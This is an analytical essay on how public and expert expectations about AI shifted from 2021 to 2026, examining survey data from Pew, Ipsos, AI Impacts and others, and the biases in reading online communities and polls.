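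The standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points for a sample of 250,000 people. On an evenly divided question, a random sample of nine people would typically be off by about 17 points, and a sample of 13 by about 14. A smaller, more traditional poll by Axios and Ipsos was much less biased than either of the big surveys. These surveys were serious attempts to describe all American adults. People join forums for other purposes, so there is little reason to expect an impression of the public based on forum users to be more accurate.

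*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, accepts that big surveys don't solve every problem but disputes how much the data defect correlation reveals. The correlation covers only errors in who takes part, and it doesn't help to judge whether a survey can track trends. If a survey overstates vaccination by about the same amount every week, it can still be right about how fast vaccination is rising. Likewise, a community whose members always expect AI to arrive 15 years earlier than other people do could show whether expectations are changing, but only if the same kinds of people keep taking part.

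### Who was on LessWrong and Twitter

LessWrong's volunteers have surveyed its community on and off since 2009. *2022 Survey Results* covers 186 people, who probably answered shortly after ChatGPT's release. They were not representative of the public. Their median age was 28, 88.5% were male, and 51% lived in the United States. The most common way they had found the site, named by 29%, was a work of Harry Potter fan fiction. About 59% worked or studied in computing, including 18% in AI.

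The 2022 LessWrong survey may not even represent LessWrong as a whole. The following year's survey, *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, invited anyone who identified with the community, including people who hardly read the site. Participation has also varied widely, from 3,083 people in 2016 to 61 in 2020. Of the 2022 respondents, 72% had not taken any earlier survey.

The median respondent expected the "singularity", which the question did not define, by 2043. A quarter said 2035 or earlier and a quarter said 2060 or later, so even this self-selected group disagreed by decades. The median had been 2067 in 2009 and 2080 in 2011, but turnover among respondents was so high that it is impossible to tell how far individuals had changed their minds.

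The 2022 median was about 17 years earlier than the date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' survey that summer. But it was later than the forecasts of ordinary Americans, who gave HLMI about even odds by 2028 in GovAI's 2018 poll. The comparison is rough, because a singularity is usually a bigger event than HLMI and many of the public's answers were probably snap judgements. Still, the polls did not support the assumption that the public would name much later dates than LessWrong readers did.

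Twitter was far larger, but a small group wrote most of its tweets. According to Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (2019), 22% of American adults used the site, and they were younger and better educated than other adults. The most active tenth of these users, or roughly one American adult in 45, wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults, while the median user posted about twice a month. Anyone who followed AI on Twitter was reading an even smaller group, because most of the heavy users wrote about other things.

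Researchers began to study tweets about ChatGPT within weeks of its release. *"I think this is the most disruptive technology"* (Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,732 tweets by early users. Most of the tweets were very positive, especially about software development and creative uses, and only a small share raised concerns such as misuse in education. *What Can ChatGPT Do?* (Taecharungroj, 2023) sorted 233,914 English-language tweets from the first month by topic and found they were mainly about using the chatbot to write stories, essays, code and prompts, and to answer questions.

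Both studies are useful records of what enthusiasts did with ChatGPT and what impressed them, but they can't show how many people were impressed. People who had never heard of ChatGPT, or who tried it and weren't impressed, had little reason to tweet about it, while someone who was excited for a month could appear in the data many times. A tweet praising code written by a chatbot is also weak evidence that the person who posted it expected change on the scale of the internet.

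### Misreading the crowd

Reading a forum could easily give the wrong idea even of what its own users thought, because some users post far more than others. Imagine a forum of 1,000 users in which the 100 most active write 80% of the posts. Suppose 70% of those 100 expect an AI revolution, compared with 30% of the other 900. Then 34% of all users expect one. But if users in each group post equally often, about 62% of posts come from people who expect a revolution, so a minority view looks like the majority view.

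Only 18% of the NLP researchers surveyed by Michael and colleagues said they routinely posted on Twitter, while 58% followed it but seldom posted. People had argued intensely on Twitter about ACL's anonymity rules, which limited how authors could share papers under review. Researchers guessed that about half of their colleagues supported such limits, but 63% did. Michael and colleagues suspect that people gave the critics too much weight.

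People also tend to assume that others share their views, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. In experiments published in 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed estimated that 62% of their fellow students would agree, while those who refused estimated that 67% would refuse. People who expected an AI revolution and people who doubted it might likewise have overestimated how many others shared their view.

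On scaling, by contrast, most respondents rejected the statement themselves but, on average, thought that nearly half of their colleagues accepted it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view and wrongly believe that their peers don't. A similar mistake could explain why some people who expected an AI revolution thought they were nearly alone. Nearly half of Americans told Ipsos in 2021 that they expected profound change, but people who rarely discuss such expectations are hard for others to find.

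A third mistake is to treat a crowd as a single person. If one user posts that chatbots are useless toys and another posts that chatbots will soon take everyone's job, a reader who sees both may complain that "people" think AI is both useless and all-powerful, although neither user believes both things. Internet users call this the "Goomba fallacy", after a cartoon that illustrated it with enemies from the *Super Mario* games. Totals for each view don't show how many people hold both. If 40% of people hold one view and 40% hold the other, the share who hold both could be anything from zero to 40%.

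To find out whether some people hold both views, a survey has to ask the same people about both. In the NLP survey, 87% thought that the field's future effect on the world would be good, yet 36% thought an AI catastrophe plausible. Among those who expected a good effect, 32% also thought a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. Some people therefore held both views, which are compatible because a technology can be likely to do good and still carry a small risk of disaster. Similarly, 23% of respondents accepted that AI could bring revolutionary change but did not think AGI should be a priority for their field.

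Even the idea of two opposing camps fits individuals badly. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to go together. The strongest pattern ran from enthusiasm for scaling to opposition, but it accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the data. Concern about fast progress was a separate pattern that accounted for 5.5%. A person's belief in scaling was therefore a fairly poor guide to their other opinions.

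The same confusion can arise over time. If a site was full of jokes about AI in 2021 and full of alarm in 2023, its users may have changed their minds, or the people who joked may have stopped posting while others started. Only a panel study could distinguish between the two.

### What online communities can show

Such communities are still useful as evidence. Members who read papers as they come out can react to them long before a polling firm asks about the subject again. The Metaculus forecast, for example, moved within weeks of the announcement of new models in spring 2022. Forums also record the reasons for people's views, which most polls do not collect. A historian who wanted to know why anyone in 2022 expected rapid progress would learn far more from a LessWrong discussion than from the Ipsos poll.

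For the same data defect correlation, Meng's formula also gives a smaller error when researchers study a community for its own sake, because their sample is a larger share of the group. The 327 NLP researchers were 5% of the group that Michael and colleagues wanted to describe, compared with 0.002% for the imaginary forum of 5,000 in a country of 260 million. With a correlation of 0.001, the error on an evenly split question would be only about 0.2 points. The correlation could be much higher in a small group, where the keenest people are often the first to answer. Michael and colleagues could estimate some of this bias by comparing their respondents with ACL's membership, but there is no membership list for "people who follow AI online".

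Hindsight also introduces bias, because after ChatGPT people naturally remembered the communities that had expected something like it and forgot others whose confident predictions had failed. A fair test of whether an informed minority gives useful early warnings would choose the communities before the outcome was known and count false alarms as well as successes. Even then, LessWrong would be a mixed case, because the typical respondent in 2011 gave a date for the singularity 13 years later than the one the typical respondent gave in 2009.

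## How expectations moved in 2023

Five surveys put much the same questions to similar groups of people before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They show that Americans became more worried about AI during 2023, and that somewhat more people worldwide expected it to change their lives. The date by which AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. The surveys are much weaker evidence of why opinion changed, because ChatGPT was only the first of several big AI events within a few months.

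### When Americans became more concerned

Pew Research Center (2026) reports how American adults have felt since 2021 about the growing use of AI in daily life. The table omits the few people who gave no answer.

| Dates of the poll | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
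| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |

About two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Americans were hardly more concerned than they had been a year earlier. Almost the whole increase came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. Pew usually polls several thousand people, so a 14-point rise is too large to be sampling error. Over the same months, the "equally" group shrank by 10 points and the "more excited" group by 5. Many people who had felt torn probably became more concerned than excited, though totals can't show who changed their answers.

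After 2021, Pew dropped the question's description of AI as programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. That change can't explain the rise in worry in 2023, because the polls of December 2022 and August 2023 both used the new wording. But worry could also have risen during 2022 without the polls showing it, if people report less worry when asked the shorter question.

The shorter question also lets people use their own idea of AI. In August 2023 they may have thought of a chatbot or a warning about human extinction, where earlier respondents had thought of speech recognition. Part of the rise may therefore come from a change in what "AI" brought to mind.

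Americans polled in August 2023 could have been reacting to any of several events earlier that year. By February, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users, according to the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that surveys opinion about AI. Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot that month. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and Google released a rival chatbot called Bard. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, then published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

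### Worry and expected change worldwide

Ipsos repeated its 2021 survey between 26 May and 9 June 2023, this time with 22,816 adults under 75 in 31 countries. According to Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023), an average of 66% expected AI products and services to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, compared with 60% in 2021.

The two averages cover different sets of countries, since only 24 countries took part both times. China, where 80% had expected a profound change in 2021, was missing from the 2023 survey. But the results for individual countries suggest that the increase was real. The share expecting a profound change rose from 76% to 82% in South Korea and from 45% to 51% in France. France's 51% was the lowest of all 31 countries in 2023, so the share must also have risen by at least 7 points in Germany and Canada, both at 44% in 2021, and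 by at least 5 in the United States and Britain, both at 46%. In all five of these Western countries, the share rose from less than half to more than half.

Nervousness about AI rose by 12 points between 2021 and 2023 across the 24 countries in both Ipsos surveys, more than anything else Ipsos measured about AI. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reported that about four in ten people said in 2021 that AI products and services made them nervous. In 2023 the average was 52%, so people were about as likely to be nervous about AI as excited about it (54%).

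Nervousness about AI was highest in mainly English-speaking countries, not in the countries that expected the most change. South Korea had the highest share of people expecting a profound change and was among the least nervous countries. A rise in worry is therefore poor evidence that people had begun to expect a bigger change.

Other answers hardly changed. As in 2021, 49% said AI had already changed their daily lives, and about half said they knew which products and services used AI. In the United States only 35% said so, down slightly from 39% in 2021, despite months of news about chatbots.

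The 49% held steady, but the gap between it and the 66% widened from 11 points in 2021 to 17 in 2023, so more people than before probably expected something new, not just more of the change they thought they had already seen. Some had large changes in mind, since 36% of workers expected AI to replace their current job.

### How threatened Americans felt, and how soon they expected advanced AI

The Sentience Institute's survey covers a wider range of beliefs. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compares answers from 1,232 American adults in late 2021 with answers from a new sample of 1,169 in spring 2023. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

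Pauketat and colleagues made 93 comparisons between the two years. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look statistically significant even if no opinion had changed, so the researchers applied a stricter test designed for large numbers of comparisons. Nine changes passed it. People felt more threatened by AI and reported seeing or hearing more about it. They thought existing AI had more of a mind, especially more ability to think analytically, and showed more moral concern for robot companions that resemble animals. They also thought sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pain and pleasure, was more likely to exist within 100 years.

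Pauketat and colleagues found that opinion on most other questions was largely the same in 2023 as in 2021. They advise caution about any trend drawn from only two surveys.

The evidence on dates is less consistent. The median forecast for sentient AI fell from 10 years away to 5, but Pauketat and colleagues say the change was not statistically significant. They also describe it as a fall of three years, which doesn't match the medians. In a later summary of the same data, the Sentience Institute calls the shorter timelines significant.

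A small change to the questionnaire could have caused part of the fall. In 2021, people typed 0 if they thought sentient AI would never exist and −1 if they thought it already did. The 2023 survey swapped the codes. The median excludes everyone who answered "never" and counts "already exists" as zero years, so someone who skimmed the instructions and typed 0 to mean "now" would have been left out of the 2021 median but would have pulled the 2023 median down.

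In a supplementary survey in June and July 2023, the Sentience Institute asked 1,099 adults when they expected more familiar milestones. The median answers were 2 years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and 5 years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. The institute left the terms undefined to find out how people understood them. Researchers usually take AGI to mean something close to human-level AI, but respondents expected AGI three years sooner, so many of them probably took "general" to mean something less impressive.

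Nobody had asked these questions in 2021, so the answers can't show whether expectations changed. A rough comparison with GovAI's 2018 poll, which used different terms and question formats, suggests the public may not have moved its forecast earlier. The five-year estimate from 2023 points to 2028, and Americans in 2018 had already given HLMI about even odds of arriving by then.

The supplementary survey also found that 49% thought AI was developing too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it too slow and 19% weren't sure. Some of its figures probably overstate support for action. When respondents were asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI down, 71% said yes, and when others were asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. Those shares add up to 108%, so some people must have been agreeing with whichever version they saw. This would matter less when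 comparing 2021 with 2023, because it should inflate agreement about equally in both years.

### Local officials

Elected officials in American counties, towns and townships also became gloomier about AI. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that polls officials, asked random samples of them the same questions in spring 2022 and spring 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023.

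| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who want regulation | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who want regulation | 75% | 84% |

In 2022, officials were evenly divided over whether AI would do good in the long run, and a year later pessimists outnumbered optimists by more than two to one. Support for regulation rose in both parties, and the increase was larger among Republicans, though not by a statistically significant amount.

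Hatz and colleagues found no significant difference between the years in officials' more specific expectations, which covered AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 on things like jobs, inequality, surveillance and the risk of war between great powers. Across both years, 48% expected AI to reduce the number of local jobs and 17% expected it to increase them. The lack of change may mean that officials' general mood darkened while their picture of the future stayed the same. But each official saw only some of the questions, and many of those on local effects got only about 300 answers a year, so the survey could easily have missed a modest shift.

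Hatz and colleagues can't say how many officials changed their minds, because they surveyed different people each time. Elections may have replaced some officials in between. But a shift in party balance doesn't explain the rise in support for regulation. Republicans, who were less keen on it, rose from 55% of the sample in 2022 to 59% in 2023, which would have lowered support slightly.

### AI researchers

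Public polls mostly measured how people felt, but in October 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers to forecast dates. Grace and colleagues report the combined forecasts from all three AI Impacts surveys, the second of which closed before ChatGPT came out.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
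| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The date for full automation of labour became 48 years earlier, but 26 of those years reversed a shift to later dates since 2016. The dates for a 10% chance were still slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers in 2023 were therefore much less inclined than those in 2016 to think HLMI would take most of the century, but no more inclined to think it might come very soon.

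Grace and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the shift, using answers from people who had given their estimates in years. They compared the average waits in the two surveys after removing the most extreme answers, so that a few responses like "a million years" wouldn't skew the averages. The wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a 95% range of 7.6 to 17.4 years. The wait for full automation of labour was 37.5 years shorter, with a range of 13 to 62. About one year of each difference comes from the time between the surveys.

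The question format doesn't explain the shift either. Even respondents who gave probabilities, a format that produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

Researchers came to expect HLMI earlier, but they still gave the same median chances of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress once it existed. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The public became more worried, but the dates it expected did not clearly change.

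### New respondents or new opinions?

Changes in who answered could have produced all of these shifts, because none of the published results track the same people over time. The risk seems greatest for the survey of researchers, which in 2023 added three conferences and a journal to the two conferences covered in 2022. But when Grace and colleagues compared authors from the original conferences with those from the added venues, the two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months. Their dates for full automation of labour differed by about six years, a small part of the 48-year shift.

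Where respondents studied matters more, since those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest. Even so, if their share of the sample had grown by 20 percentage points, the combined date would have moved by only about two years. The 2023 sample also included few people preoccupied with the subject, as only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. But the field was growing quickly, so some of the shift may still come from newcomers with different views.

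Births, deaths and migration can't change the US population much in eight months. So if Pew's figures are right, at least 14% of adults must have moved into the "more concerned" group between December 2022 and August 2023. The true number could be higher, since others may have moved out.

### New evidence or more attention?

To some extent, AI researchers' forecasts moved most for tasks that chatbots had suddenly become good at. Among respondents who gave years, the average expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by about six years, and the wait for good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by about five. The expected wait for AI to replace truck drivers or prove publishable mathematical theorems barely changed. The estimates for individual tasks are imprecise, but this is roughly the pattern one would expect if researchers were responding to their experience with ChatGPT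 and GPT-4.

The size of the HLMI shift is harder to explain this way. Of the 32 narrow tasks in both surveys, 21 were given earlier dates and 11 later ones, and on average the dates moved only one year earlier. Someone who estimated the date of HLMI from the difficulty of the remaining tasks would not normally move it by 13 years in response. Researchers may have thought progress would speed up after the milestones on the list, or they may never have derived their HLMI dates from particular tasks. GovAI's 2019 survey supports the second explanation, since it found no significant correlation between people's forecasts for milestones and for HLMI. In that case, a general impression that the field had sped up could move the distant HLMI date a long way and the nearer task dates hardly at all.

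For the public, extra attention to AI seems at least as important as direct experience. Americans in the AIMS survey reported both more exposure to stories about AI and feeling more threatened by it. In a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered voters, cited by Grace and colleagues, only a third had tried AI, and they were generally less concerned than the rest, who knew it mainly from others' accounts. This doesn't prove that using a chatbot makes people less worried, because people who were already relaxed about AI may have been keener to try one.

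Politics may have had a similar effect on local officials. The number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. Officials who heard their party's leaders call for rules might have come to support regulation without changing their view of the technology. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts credit ChatGPT with the surge in regulation, but say they can't rule out other influences over the same period.

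### Whether ChatGPT caused the shift

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) compares the introduction of ChatGPT to an earthquake and links it to a sudden shift in attitudes. The timing fits, but Ipsos had no poll between December 2021 and May 2023, so its figures would look the same whether opinion moved when image generators became popular in 2022, when ChatGPT came out, or when the two public letters appeared. The AIMS survey has a gap of similar length.

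Pew's December 2022 poll is the most useful for dating the change, because it separates the release of ChatGPT from what followed. It shows no large immediate effect on how worried Americans were. A delayed effect is still possible, since most people can't have tried the chatbot within two weeks, and it took until February to reach 100 million monthly users. ChatGPT's success also encouraged Microsoft and Google to release their own chatbots quickly, and probably gave the letters a much larger audience. It is reasonable to say that ChatGPT set off the events that worried people in 2023, but the polls can't separate its effect from that of GPT-4, the letters or the news coverage. Monthly polls from December to August might have done so, especially if they had recorded who had used a chatbot.

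The Metaculus forecast for "weak" AGI moved mostly before ChatGPT's release, from 2047 to 2028 in the year to October 2022. By December 2023 it had moved only about two years closer, to March 2026, according to the Sentience Institute. The forecast for the harder question moved more after the release, from 2040 to August 2032.

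## Public and expert expectations, 2024 to 2026

By early 2026, about half of American adults used AI chatbots. More Americans than in 2024 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and young adults had become about as worried as most older people. But the total share who were worried and the share who expected a profound change in their own daily lives had barely changed since 2023. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 predicted an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than those surveyed a year before.

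### How big a change people expected

Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the results, reports that an average of 66% expected AI products and services to profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. The average was also 66% in 2023. The share who said AI had already done so rose from 49% to 54%. China, where 85% said so, was missing from the 2023 survey, but its return accounts for only about one point of the rise.

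| Country | Will profoundly change my daily life, 2025 | Same question, 2026 | Already has, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 88% | 85% |
| India | 65% | 84% | 78% |
| South Korea | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Japan | 63% | 64% | 45% |
| Germany | 59% | 55% | 33% |
| United States | 58% | 53% | 36% |
| Britain | 58% | 51% | 35% |
| France | 57% | 50% | 32% |
| Canada | 61% | 49% | 34% |

Expectations fell in several Western countries between 2025 and 2026. If each national sample has about 1,000 people, a change of less than roughly 5 points could be sampling error. Canada's 12-point fall clearly exceeds that, while the American fall is borderline. India's 19-point rise is so large that it seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered than a change in opinion.

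The 2026 results also allow a rough check on what people expected in 2021. Late that year, 46% of Americans expected a profound change within three to five years. That period was nearly over by spring 2026, when 36% said AI had profoundly changed their lives in the previous three to five years. In South Korea, 76% had expected a profound change and 75% reported one. Different people answered each time, so nobody can say whose expectations came true. Americans may have expected too much, or they may have got used to chatbots and stopped seeing them as profound.

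In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 53% said AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. Another 34% said "some", 8% "not much" and 4% "not at all". According to Fox News, overall sentiment was the same as two years earlier, so the main shift was from "some" to "a lot".

This helps explain why Ipsos found no increase. A person who went from expecting some change to expecting a lot could have agreed with the Ipsos statement both times. The Ipsos question was also about "my daily life", and people might expect AI to transform the country without changing their own routine much. On this reading, the share of Americans who expected AI to matter stayed about the same, but many of them came to expect more from it. Neither pollster asked people to compare AI with the internet or the Industrial Revolution, so "a lot"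 could still mean much less than an AI revolution.

People's use of AI grew more than its reported effect on their daily lives. Quinnipiac University in the US interviewed 1,397 adults in March 2026 by dialling random telephone numbers. In the resulting report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. But the share who said AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot stayed at 21%, and 17% said it didn't affect them at all. In the Fox News poll, 53% of voters said AI was not very useful or not at all useful to them from day to day.

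What people mean by "AI" has probably changed as well. For *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults in February for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. The share who had heard a lot about AI was 48%, up from 26% in December 2022. A trend line starting in 2021 therefore compares opinions of two rather different things, even when the question stays the same.

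### Jobs

Americans became more pessimistic about the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked about the next 20 years, while Quinnipiac and a May CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults set no time limit.

| Poll | Fewer jobs | More jobs | Little or no difference | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 64% | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| Pew, June 2026 | 71% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
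| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | 56% | 13% | 24% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% | 7% | 18% | 5% |
| CBS, May 2026 | 65% | 18% | 17% | none |

In Pew's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to more jobs did not change. The share expecting fewer jobs rose, while the share expecting little difference fell, and the share who weren't sure fell by less. Quinnipiac University (2026), which compares the two years, found that the shares expecting more jobs and little difference both fell. Fewer Americans now think AI will leave the number of jobs roughly as it is. This is better evidence than a rise in worry would be that people expect AI to have a larger effect.

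The share of optimists differs across the three polls. CBS found that 18% expected more jobs, while Pew found 5% a month later. CBS counted every respondent under one of three answers, so people with no opinion apparently had to pick one. In Pew's poll, 14% chose "not sure". The difference between CBS's 65% and Pew's 71% therefore doesn't show whether opinion changed between May and June.

In Gallup's 2017 survey, 73% of Americans thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, so 71% is not a record. The wording was different, and each pollster's own series does show a rise since 2024, but most Americans expected AI to cause job losses long before they had used a chatbot.

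Far fewer people expected to lose their own job. Among employed Americans in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. The figure was 24% in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025, so the rise came after April 2025. Its exact size is uncertain because the latest poll included only 800 workers. Worry about other people's work is more common than worry about one's own, and many people worry about someone in their household. *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked about the whole household. In that poll, 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, up slightly from 68% in 2023.

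### Worry levelled off, except among the young

Americans' feelings about AI in daily life barely changed after 2023 in Pew's surveys. The share who were more concerned than excited was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 11% to 9%, which is within the margin of error.

Although overall concern has been steady, Pew Research Center (2026) found that it kept rising among adults under 30. Among people aged 30 and over, it rose mainly in the first two years after 2021. In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority had said so, and about a tenth were more excited than concerned. The share of under-30s who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, level with people aged 30 to 64.

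Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans on business and technology with Bentley University, also found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. The shift was sharpest among young adults, who had grown more sceptical about AI's overall impact, how businesses use it and its effect on jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z adults (born from 1997 onwards) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964).

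Ignorance of AI is a poor explanation. Nearly two-thirds of Generation Z told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal or a good amount about it, compared with 29% of baby boomers. These are self-ratings, but young people do seem to encounter AI most often. They are also looking for first jobs, which may make forecasts about the labour market feel more personal, although none of these polls can show whether this is the reason.

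Young people aren't more worried about AI in every respect. Across the 32 countries Ipsos surveyed, people under 35 were the age group most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and also the most likely to be excited about it (56%). When YouGov (2026) asked Americans about the pace of AI around the start of June, 28% of adults under 45 said it was about right, compared with 18% of older people. This needn't contradict Pew, since many adults under 45 are well past 30, but it is a reason not to treat young people as a bloc.

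### "Faster than I expected"

In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked people how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. Just over half (51%) said it was faster, 38% said about as fast, 8% said not as fast, and 4% gave no answer. Because the question was about pace, the 51% doesn't prove that most people failed to see an AI revolution coming.

The answers don't show who had expected an AI revolution, because respondents weren't asked what they had expected or when they had formed that expectation. For example, three people might all answer "faster". One used to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2060 and now expects it in 2040. Another has moved from 2035 to 2029. The third never thought about AI until a colleague started using a chatbot. Only the third was caught completely unawares, and the second had expected an AI revolution all along.

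Hindsight bias may also distort the answers. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. Someone who expected nothing in 2020 may sincerely recall thinking rapid progress was likely and answer "about as fast". This would make the public look less surprised than it was. Alarming headlines could have the opposite effect, because people who never had an expectation can still feel that AI is moving fast. Quinnipiac offered no answer for people who had expected nothing in particular, and hardly anyone declined to answer.

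Some respondents may also have used the question to say that they disliked the pace. Women were more likely than men to say "faster" (56% to 45%) and to be very concerned about AI (44% to 32%). Democrats differed from Republicans in the same way. People can easily confuse "faster than I expected" with "faster than I would like" in a telephone interview, although those who worry more may really have been more surprised.

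Forecasts that people gave at the time are much better evidence than later recollections. In GovAI's 2018 survey, Americans gave high-level machine intelligence about even odds of arriving by 2028. Many of those answers were probably guesses that people soon forgot, since firm beliefs should have left few people surprised in 2026. If so, the 2018 poll overstates how much the public foresaw, and the 2026 recollections can't be used to work out by how much.

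### Polls after the summer of 2026

Several pollsters returned to the subject in September and October 2026, after a summer of security incidents involving AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Current and former employees of the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI had agreed with him.

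AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports on a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published on 8 October. In the poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. According to AP, roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

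Worry about the pace of AI was already widespread before the summer's events, so they may not explain the AP-NORC result. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in a YouGov poll of 9–11 May, 71% said it was moving too fast. Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Among those with an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, more than in the AP-NORC poll. The polls put different questions to different samples, so they don't show that worry about the pace fell.

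Quinnipiac's polls offer a cleaner test because they asked the same question before and after the summer. The share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Warnings about AI agents may have changed what people feared without changing how many expected AI to harm their own lives.

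CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most were worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use it to harm others. When Quinnipiac made respondents choose between similar fears, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Very few of CBS's respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Most preferred to slow it down, though they thought the country needed it to compete and hoped for medical discoveries. Those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

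ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos poll, published on 21 October, in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. They split almost evenly, 50% to 49%, on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. As with jobs, people thought AI was worse for the country than for themselves. Among adults under 30, 65% thought it was bad for society, compared with 53% of people aged 40 and over.

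### A high risk is different from a forecast

In the same ABC poll, 33% of Americans said the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction, the least common of the fears that ABC reports. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). People who saw a high risk of extinction did not necessarily expect it to happen.

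People can call a risk high without thinking the outcome is probable. Most people would call a one in ten chance of dying in an operation a high risk, but most of those who accepted it would still expect to survive. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at 9% on average. Someone who agreed with that estimate could truthfully tell ABC that the risk was high and still think human survival much more likely than not.

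Four polls from 2026 show how much people's answers depend on the wording of the questions. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026).

| What respondents said | Share | Poll |
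|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac, September |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | Public First, September |
| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | ABC, October |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | *The Argument*, June |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | Public First, September |

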